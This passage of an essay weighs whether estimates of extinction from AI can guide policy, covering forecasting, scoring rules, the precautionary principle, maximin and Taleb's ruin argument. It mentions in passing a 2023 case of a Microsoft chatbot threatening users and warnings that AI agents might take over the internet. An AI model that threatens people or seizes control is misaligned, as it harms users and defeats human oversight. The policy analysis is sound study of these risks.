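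Asteroids are the exception, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. If each tenfold rise in energy made impacts, say, eight times rarer, they could extend that pattern to impacts larger than anyone has seen. Scientists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough for agriculture to collapse. By combining the frequency pattern with the size threshold, they can estimate the probability of a catastrophic impact even though no human has witnessed one.

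The asteroid model works because the same physics governs small impacts and large ones. Small AI accidents can't be used in the same way to estimate the risk of extinction if Hubinger is right that present models pose little danger and superintelligence a great deal. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would match the human brain and estimating how many computations the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones behind the asteroid model, and add that even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

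A reader commenting under the essay argued that AI risk also differs from asteroid risk in having no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance that it hits Earth if nobody does anything. AI exists only through human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making products that people will buy. A forecaster who wants the risk "without safety measures" therefore has to imagine an AI industry that doesn't do this work.

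*AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosopher Cappelen and a co-author, makes rough estimates of p(doom) by setting out four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

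Such a scheme shows what a person must believe to reach a given figure, but the result is reliable only if the inputs are. Suppose humanity dies out only if all four protections fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, gets $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Chances of 80% each give 41%, and chances of 20% each give 0.16%. None of the four chances comes from a theory or a record, and moderate disagreements about each one multiply into a very large disagreement about extinction.

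### A guess without a shown method

That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's judgment still needs a basis in cases or theory, and that asking people to trust it only excuses the forecaster from showing one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, an AI specialist near the high end of the specialists' range and a superforecaster near the low end of the superforecasters' range gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 that differed by a factor of at least 100.

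The participants also wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found more telling than the numbers. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the participants had evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

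The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz draws the same conclusion from the spread. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she writes that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a group of experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most people by 2200 at 30.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they would trust the superforecasters if they had to trust one group. Someone who knew nothing about the risk would have no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure.

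People outside the AI companies may not realise that researchers' estimates of extinction risk are guesses. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most of the probabilities ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a known procedure. When a researcher at an AI company says 20%, people reasonably assume that this number does too. The economist and columnist Tim Harford describes the real procedure as "why not just make up a number" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

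Hickman thinks avoiding numbers is worse. People who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in phrases like "very unlikely" or "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. She also values the way forecasts move as evidence comes in. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles claiming that Russia probably wouldn't invade, or that it definitely wouldn't.

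The forecasters in that case could watch troops gathering on a border, and events showed within three months that their forecasts were useful. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of human extinction against events in that way.

Another of her examples better supports using numbers, though partly unintentionally. She imagines an optimist who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Both then learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist had given this a 1% chance, and now raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But if she saw a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, her original estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, ten times what it was. If she had called extinction "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after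 it, nobody could have caught the mistake. Numbers let people check whether somebody's beliefs are consistent, although consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

### Why a forecaster's record doesn't settle it

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a prediction if the earlier ones came true. A scoring rule, a formula that grades probability forecasts against what happened, turns those earlier predictions into a record. Two rules are common. If $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave, the logarithmic rule awards

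$$\ln q \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \ln(1-q) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The Brier penalty is $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no rule for scoring forecasts can catch someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F's better record to show.

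Let $\varepsilon$ be the floor, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below $\varepsilon$. On one of those, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by $(\varepsilon-p)^2$, which averages $\varepsilon^2/3$ as $p$ runs from 0 to $\varepsilon$. Under the logarithmic rule, F's expected advantage is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon},$$

and this averages about $\varepsilon/4$. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all events falls below the floor, so over the whole record each advantage shrinks by another factor of $\varepsilon$.

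Luck can easily hide an advantage that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of $N$ scores typically differs from its expected value by $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. F's advantage $d$ is distinguishable from luck only when it is larger than that, so $N$ must exceed $0.1/d^2$. The number of scores needed therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ when $d$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and as $1/\varepsilon^6$ when $d$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$.

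| | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage on events below the floor | $\varepsilon/4$ | $\varepsilon^2/3$ |
| F's average advantage over all events | $\varepsilon^2/4$ | $\varepsilon^3/3$ |
| Forecasts needed | $1.6/\varepsilon^4$, or 160 million | $0.9/\varepsilon^6$, or 900 billion |

These match the essay's figures of around a hundred million and a trillion, and being 95% sure would require several times more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether they systematically overestimate rare risks.

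That is too strong, because the enormous numbers arise only when F and G forecast different events. Chance then affects each score separately, and has a much larger effect than the difference between F and G. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on everything above 1%, so the effect of chance on those questions would cancel out. The number of questions needed would then grow only with $1/\varepsilon^2$. About 100,000 questions would be enough for 95% confidence under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events below the floor.

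Testing a forecaster only on rare events would take even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on each of 300 unrelated questions and none of the events happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So a few hundred questions could expose a forecaster who says 1% about one-in-a-million events, but showing that one in a million is right would take millions of questions.

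Somebody could have an excellent record on other rare events, such as earthquakes and coups, and still have no idea whether people can control a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a successful election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land. Their case against track records depends much more on this point than on the arithmetic.

Hickman replies that forecasters build up a relevant record because they also answer shorter-term questions about AI. If someone is always surprised by how fast AI improves, people have reason to discount that person's view that it is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. It is less clear that this skill helps much in forecasting extinction, since two people can agree on when superintelligence will arrive and disagree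 completely about what it will do.

Better forecasters may not make estimates of extinction risk much more reliable. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on less traditional ones.

Reciprocal scoring is a method for questions that take too long to resolve. It rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the best way to predict a careful forecaster is to estimate the truth as well as one can. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. The 2022 tournament has also published its medians, so the next group could predict one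 another quite well by repeating them. Their estimates might then agree more closely even if nobody had learned more about the risk.

### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor think the shared bias is upward. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will see a serious chance that it goes badly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that giving a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction from AI. If there is little evidence that could change forecasters'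 minds, their forecasts will largely reflect the beliefs they started with.

These pressures are plausible, but others could push the estimates down. People who are sure AI will kill everyone may refuse to work at an AI company, and those who do work there have money and careers that depend on the view that the risk is acceptable. Véliz suspects that many technology executives overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. Nobody has measured these effects against each other, so a minister who knows there is an upward bias still can't tell how much to take off the figure.

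Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the penalties for wrong forecasts lead unsure forecasters to lean towards high estimates. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that never happens is penalised by only about 0.01.

A footnote in the same essay gives a more exact version. A forecaster with a range of estimates does best by reporting their mean, which can be far above the median. Suppose someone thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. To most people, 0.1% might look like this person's honest view and 3.4% like an exaggeration. For a cost-benefit analysis, though, the mean is the correct input because it gives the 10% possibility its proper weight.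 The gap between the mean and the median is therefore a reason to interpret the figures carefully, but it doesn't make them too high for economists' cost-benefit analyses.

### Probability and confidence

The hardest question for Narayanan and Kapoor is why it should matter that an estimate is poorly founded. They warn that if a government simply multiplied the probability by the number of lives at stake, even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But a defender of expected value can agree that the 1% is unreliable and still do the multiplication, since a government has to use some figure and an average over all the possibilities is the best it has.

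*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence, meaning how sound a basis the analyst has for that probability. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows a tied race, or because the analyst has never looked at the race. In classical decision theory, the two estimates should lead to the same choice, but an American jury isn't supposed to convict someone merely because guilt is probable. It also needs concrete evidence, because many people think the state shouldn't harm anyone on a hunch.

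Confidence in an estimate can be divided into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would change with further study. Presidents have acted on these as well as on the probability itself. In 2007, American intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they reported low confidence because they couldn't find the rest of the programme. George W. Bush decided not to strike. In 2011, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound in Pakistan at between 60% and 95%, and Obama ordered the raid. The probability was lower than at al-Kibar and the disagreement was wider. But after months of work, analysts had stopped finding useful evidence, and bin Laden might leave at any time, whereas the Syrian reactor was still years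 from producing material for a bomb.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials think this way. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. The descriptions separately varied each part of confidence: the reliability of the evidence, disagreement among the analysts, and the prospect of learning more. The last two changed how strongly the officials supported acting, as did the probability itself, while the effect of reliable evidence on that support narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of learning more had at least twice as much influence on whether officials wanted to wait as on any of their other answers. Because the cases were hypothetical, the survey can't establish how large the effects would be in a real crisis.

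Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of the three parts, the evidence and the range of opinion. They are right about both, but the third part, how much new evidence could change a forecast, may count against their argument. If, as they say, little evidence could change anyone's forecast, then a government gains little by waiting for a better one. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly observe that any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is mostly speculation, but may still be as good a basis for a decision as anyone will get in time.

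AI research could produce better evidence, for instance about whether methods of controlling AI systems keep working as the systems become more capable. That would be a reason to wait if the dangerous years are far off, but Hubinger thinks they could fall within the decade.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

Low confidence in the estimates matters to Narayanan and Kapoor mainly because governments might act on them. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since people can ignore the odds, but citizens can't ignore a law. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster has to explain it first.

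Their example is a restriction on open models, which companies release for anyone to download and run. Some companies and many users benefit from open models and would lose them, while the danger is speculative and in the future. A researcher's belief that the probability of extinction is more than 10% would be a poor justification to offer a business that had just lost the software it was built on. The argument has less force against policies that place little burden on people. A government that funds safety research spends taxpayers' money on work that may produce nothing useful, as it does with most research, but it doesn't forbid anything.

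Leaving companies alone can also impose risks on people. Véliz, who doubts the forecasts, says that the people carrying most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions, and she compares the companies to bankers who gambled with other people's lives before the 2008 financial crisis. People whom a company exposes to danger could also ask the state to explain why it allows this. If reasonable people can reject an estimate of 10%, they can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

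Commenters under the essay soon raised this objection. One asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. Hickman raised the same objection in her reply, asking how much more probable it would become.

In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who use high estimates to argue for laws restricting freedom must justify those estimates and address possible upward biases. The same standard would apply, they say, to anyone who used low estimates to argue for restrictions. This is a reasonable burden of proof. It means that a government without good evidence shouldn't ban open models, but it doesn't mean that the risk is low.

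It also doesn't cover their own claim that restrictions would increase the danger. That claim is a causal prediction about the future, and it needs evidence as much as Hubinger's 10% does. They promised to argue for it in a later essay.

They also find it hard to avoid using numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They didn't offer that figure as a forecast, but it shows that they have a rough idea of what counts as a low risk.

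### The authors' position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out the view of AI behind their policy advice. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They later renamed their newsletter after the essay and announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they planned to expand the essay into a book for 2027.

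When Hubinger's 10% estimate became news in September 2026, they published an essay arguing that alignment alone can't make AI safe. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), the essay didn't respond directly to the estimate. They then reposted their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), with a preface that calls the new estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

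In the preface, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead anyone, and that they think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts. Narayanan advises a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the 2022 tournament. They don't expect safety advocates to stop quoting probabilities, but they want policymakers to understand that these numbers, unlike almost all the other quantitative forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

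A follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), concedes more to the other side than the 2024 essay did. It says it is reasonable to believe that policymakers are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks, even if superintelligence is left out. It points to pandemics, where a 2019 report from a body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments didn't pay it before Covid-19 and have paid only a fraction of what is needed since. The follow-up even says that Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet deserves study.

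They also accept expected-value calculations for biological risks and object only to extending them to the distant future or to extinction from AI. Shulman and Thornley's package consists mostly of pandemic measures, and much of it might survive this criticism. Its AI safety spending would have to be justified by dangers that have better evidence behind them than superintelligence does.

In the same essay, they say the warnings of extinction may be "sincere but simply wrong", a possibility they think few people have considered. Their argument about probabilities doesn't establish this. They have shown that Hubinger can't justify 10%, but 10% could still be too low. To call the warnings wrong, they must rely on their view that AI will be "only" as important as the industrial revolution, which is also a forecast about something without precedent. A reader who doubts that forecast could accept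 nearly everything they say about the estimates and still think superintelligence too dangerous to build.

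## Two opposite conclusions from having no probability

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI, a government still has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence, since they will keep trying unless someone stops them. Some people think that ignorance this deep is a reason to hold back, while others conclude from it that people should go ahead.

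### The precautionary principle

The case for holding back usually rests on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. Governments endorsed a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" if there was a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't settle what to do, because nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how much harm it is likely to prevent.

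Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever creates a possible danger to prove that it is safe, and require governments to regulate even if nobody can show that harm is likely. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein rejects this in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because, he writes, it "leads in no directions at all". Doing nothing also carries risk, so a government that took the strong principle literally could neither act nor refrain from acting. It would have to ban companies from building superintelligence because nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe, but also reject the ban because nobody can prove that humanity is safe without whatever superintelligence might have done for it.

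Sunstein kept a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Third, risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't. Only the third ground is much help to someone who has no probability at all. The first is advice to do the expected-value calculation properly, as Shulman and Thornley try to do.

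Sunstein makes another proposal for irreversible harms in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When regulators don't know how large or likely a harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays a small sum today for the right to buy shares at a fixed price next year. A government could apply this to AI by paying for inspectors and for the legal and technical means to shut down a data centre, without deciding yet whether to use them. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein describes precaution more generally as a kind of "regulatory insurance". The comparison is good, but insurance has a price, and deciding whether to pay it requires a rough sense of how likely the harm is. A homeowner insures against fire and not against meteorites because she has some idea of how often each destroys a house.

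### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin, a rule from decision theory, seems to avoid probabilities altogether. A person who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To do this, they need to rank the outcomes but don't need to know how likely any of them is.

| | Superintelligence is controllable | Superintelligence is uncontrollable | It is controllable, and nothing else could stop some other disaster |
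|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | Large benefits soon | Everyone dies | Humanity survives |
| Hold back | Benefits come late or never | Life goes on much as now | Everyone dies |

If only the first two columns are possible, holding back is clearly the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is missing the benefits.

Maximin would be absurd if applied everywhere. Nobody would cross a road to collect a fortune, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable only in unusual circumstances, when the people choosing have no reliable way to assign probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and would risk outcomes that hardly anyone could accept if they chose another option. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based what he called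 a core precautionary principle on these conditions, and added that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

Extinction from AI certainly meets the third condition and, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, seems to meet the first. The second is much more doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country may find life without superintelligence good enough, but someone with an incurable disease may not live long enough to benefit under a cautious policy. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths that it could have prevented, or about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only the living, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the benefits are too small to matter much is making a judgement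 about that trade-off, even if they never put a number on it.

The third column of the table covers the possibility that an engineered pandemic is coming that only a superintelligence could stop. If that possibility is included, the worst outcome of holding back is also extinction, so maximin gives no guidance. A related rule, minimax regret, takes account of missed benefits, but whoever uses it must also decide which outcomes to include.

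Defenders of precaution can dismiss the third column as far-fetched only by making a judgment about probability. Hopster, a philosopher who defends precaution in climate policy, notes that writers on the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility. That restriction is sensible, but "realistic" can hardly mean anything except "not too unlikely". Defenders of precaution don't need to say whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or 20%, but they do need to say that it is above whatever threshold they use to dismiss the pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop.

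The answer also depends on who is choosing. If humanity made one decision together, maximin might well favour holding back. But if two rival countries each believe that the other will build superintelligence whatever happens, holding back no longer protects either of them from extinction, and it adds the danger of domination by the rival, so caution could lead both to go ahead.

Some philosophers doubt that one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's version and points to navigation, where people take many different precautions that nobody can rank from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to defend giving the worst case extra weight. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance,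 the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention for their own sake. Only ambiguity aversion depends on lacking a sharp probability. A risk-avoider could accept a precise figure of 1% and still want to spend more on reducing the risk than expected value would justify.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, thinks nobody should weigh certain losses against gains. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a loss ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their example is a gambler who loses everything and so can't return to the game.

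A simple bet shows why averages mislead here. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of adding 10% to a gambler's money and a 1% chance of wiping it out. The bet has an excellent expected value, because a round raises the gambler's money by 8.9% on average. If a large crowd of gamblers each play 100 rounds, their average fortune will be about 5,000 times what they started with. But 63% of them will have nothing, and the average is high only because the others are so rich. There is only one humanity, so it can't spread its bets over a crowd.

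Repeated exposure also makes ruin more likely. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 63% after 10,000 exposures and above 99% after 50,000. Anyone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

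They also have an argument that applies to a single exposure. Extinction lasts forever, so they count the harm as infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. If that is right, a government only needs to know whether the risk is zero, not how large it is.

The paper applies this reasoning only to harm that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local, but calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants. Superintelligence would surely belong in the same category as the crops, since a program can copy itself to other countries in seconds.

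They also argue that people who doubt climate models should want more precaution, because greater uncertainty means a wider range of outcomes, including more disastrous ones. The same could apply to people who doubt forecasts about AI. But this assumes that doubt widens the range without shifting its centre. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are biased upwards, and anyone who agrees would also shift the centre towards less disastrous outcomes.

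The assumption of infinite harm is the weakest part of the case. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the consequences of being wrong are eternal. They object that assigning infinite harm to an unlikely outcome ends any reasoned debate about priorities. It also doesn't justify precaution, because if holding back has even a tiny chance of leading to extinction, the expected harm is infinite either way.

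Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating the probability of some risks as practically zero. They argue that ordinary natural variation can't be very dangerous, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That is reasonable, but it is still a judgement about probability, based on a long record that doesn't cover the present. Even if no one builds superintelligence, nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses will remain, and people have lived with those for less than a century.

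The argument from repeated exposure doesn't depend on infinite harm, but it does depend on the risk continuing to recur. If the first generation of superintelligent systems carried a 1% risk of extinction and each later generation carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2%. Some people hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would protect humanity against later ones, which would make the decision more like a single large gamble than a lifetime of gambling. Others expect many companies to keep building new systems with new flaws, so they think the comparison to a gambler is a good one.

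The paper's own example, genetically modified crops, shows how hard it is to lift a precaution. Genetically modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014, and no global disaster has followed. Taleb and his co-authors wouldn't accept this as evidence of safety, since they reject any argument that ruin is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. Their logic is right, but a government that reasoned this way could never learn from experience that a ban had been unnecessary.

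### Waiting for evidence

Most governments fall somewhere between treating extinction as inevitable and ignoring it, and in practice they argue about how much evidence to wait for. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can study their risks, so governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for good evidence may leave people unprotected.

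In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took a similar position that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

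Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence gives a distorted picture. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Evidence about unprecedented failures is missing almost by definition. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

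The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the danger was real in all of them. To find out whether demands for evidence usually lead governments to the wrong decision, someone would also have to count the false alarms.

Casper and his co-authors make a better argument when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They say that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By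 their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

This greatly weakens the dilemma, since a government can act early without committing to much. Probability still matters. Casper and his co-authors call some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the dangers that AI poses to society, and a person who thought those dangers imaginary would disagree. But accepting that the risk justifies some paperwork requires far less than accepting Hubinger's 10%.

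The measures also work only if there are signs of the danger beforehand. Taleb and colleagues insist that evidence of ruin always comes too late. If a superintelligence could go from harmless to lethal without warning, years of incident reports about weaker systems might reveal nothing important. Reporting is much more useful against a danger that grows in stages.

### The case for carrying on

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He recommends what he calls "radical agnosticism" about AI's long-term effects. He doubts that anyone can see far enough ahead to tell reliable stories about extinction, rather than disputing particular ones.

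Cowen's main example is the printing press. When it was invented, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. It helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and may have contributed to the wars of religion. Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". A gifted forecaster in the 1450s might have correctly predicted a century of religious war and advised princes to smash the presses. That would have been bad advice, because it overlooked benefits that were harder to imagine. Cowen says the same of fossil fuels and fire.

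Cowen thinks pessimism comes partly from the way people reason about the future. Destroying something is easier than creating it, and a story about destruction is easier to tell because it may need only one clever machine and one mistake. A story about things going well depends on millions of people noticing problems and adjusting to them, and nobody can describe all their adjustments in advance. Cowen appeals to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among everyone in a society. If he is right, people who spend years thinking about extinction will tend to become more worried even if they learn nothing new about AI.

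A long argument adds to the problem by giving people an illusion of foresight. Cowen mocks "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If a reader finds each of nine steps 80% likely, given the ones before, the whole chain is only about 13% likely, even though no single step seemed weak. New concepts make the problem worse because nobody has tested them on anything else.

But this criticism applies only when extinction depends on a single chain of assumptions. If AI could kill everyone in several independent ways, refuting the argument for one doesn't refute the others. A forecast that AI will go well can also depend on a long chain of assumptions, even if nobody has listed them.

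Cowen's agnosticism invites the question of whether anyone would board a plane with no idea if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only a period of physical safety and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever people decide about AI. Since they will face radical uncertainty anyway, he thinks they may as well seek AI's benefits, which might include help with other existential risks and longer American leadership. If America waited, China might get there first, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports alignment research, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

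Others have since argued for similar policies. In a December 2024 post quoted by Casper and colleagues, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended making society more resilient to AI's harms and were wary of restricting who may build it. Their position is more moderate than Cowen's because they want governments to work on reducing the uncertainty.

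### Ignorance is not safety

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. (MR is *Marginal Revolution*, Cowen's blog.) The fallacy is arguing that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander looked for a hidden premise that would make Cowen's argument valid, but found none that holds up.

Perhaps Cowen is relying on a base rate. Alexander suggests that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed everyone, so the rate is about 0%. But there is no agreed rule for choosing which cases to count, and one could just as well count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species arose from human ancestors. Alexander says the new species wiped out the old one each time, so that rate is about 100%.

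Richards and colleagues dispute the idea behind the second list. They argue that superior intelligence doesn't decide such extinctions, and give the example of plants in the Late Devonian period. As plants spread, they changed the atmosphere, which is believed to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good reason to distrust the 100%, but it is hardly reassuring, because plants contributed to the loss without any goals, as a side effect of growing.

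Cowen, who calls all specific scenarios "pretty unlikely", might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But listing a hundred futures doesn't give each of them a 1% chance, as Alexander shows with the imaginary case of an alien starship approaching Earth. If it did, anyone could lower the chance of extinction by thinking of more harmless endings. Extinction also includes every scenario in which everyone dies, so it isn't a specific scenario. If there were twenty separate ways for everyone to die, each with a 0.5% chance, each would be pretty unlikely, but the total chance would still be about 10%.

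The remaining possibility is a rule that people should treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls that in the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of transmission between humans. There was no evidence against it either, because nobody had studied the question.

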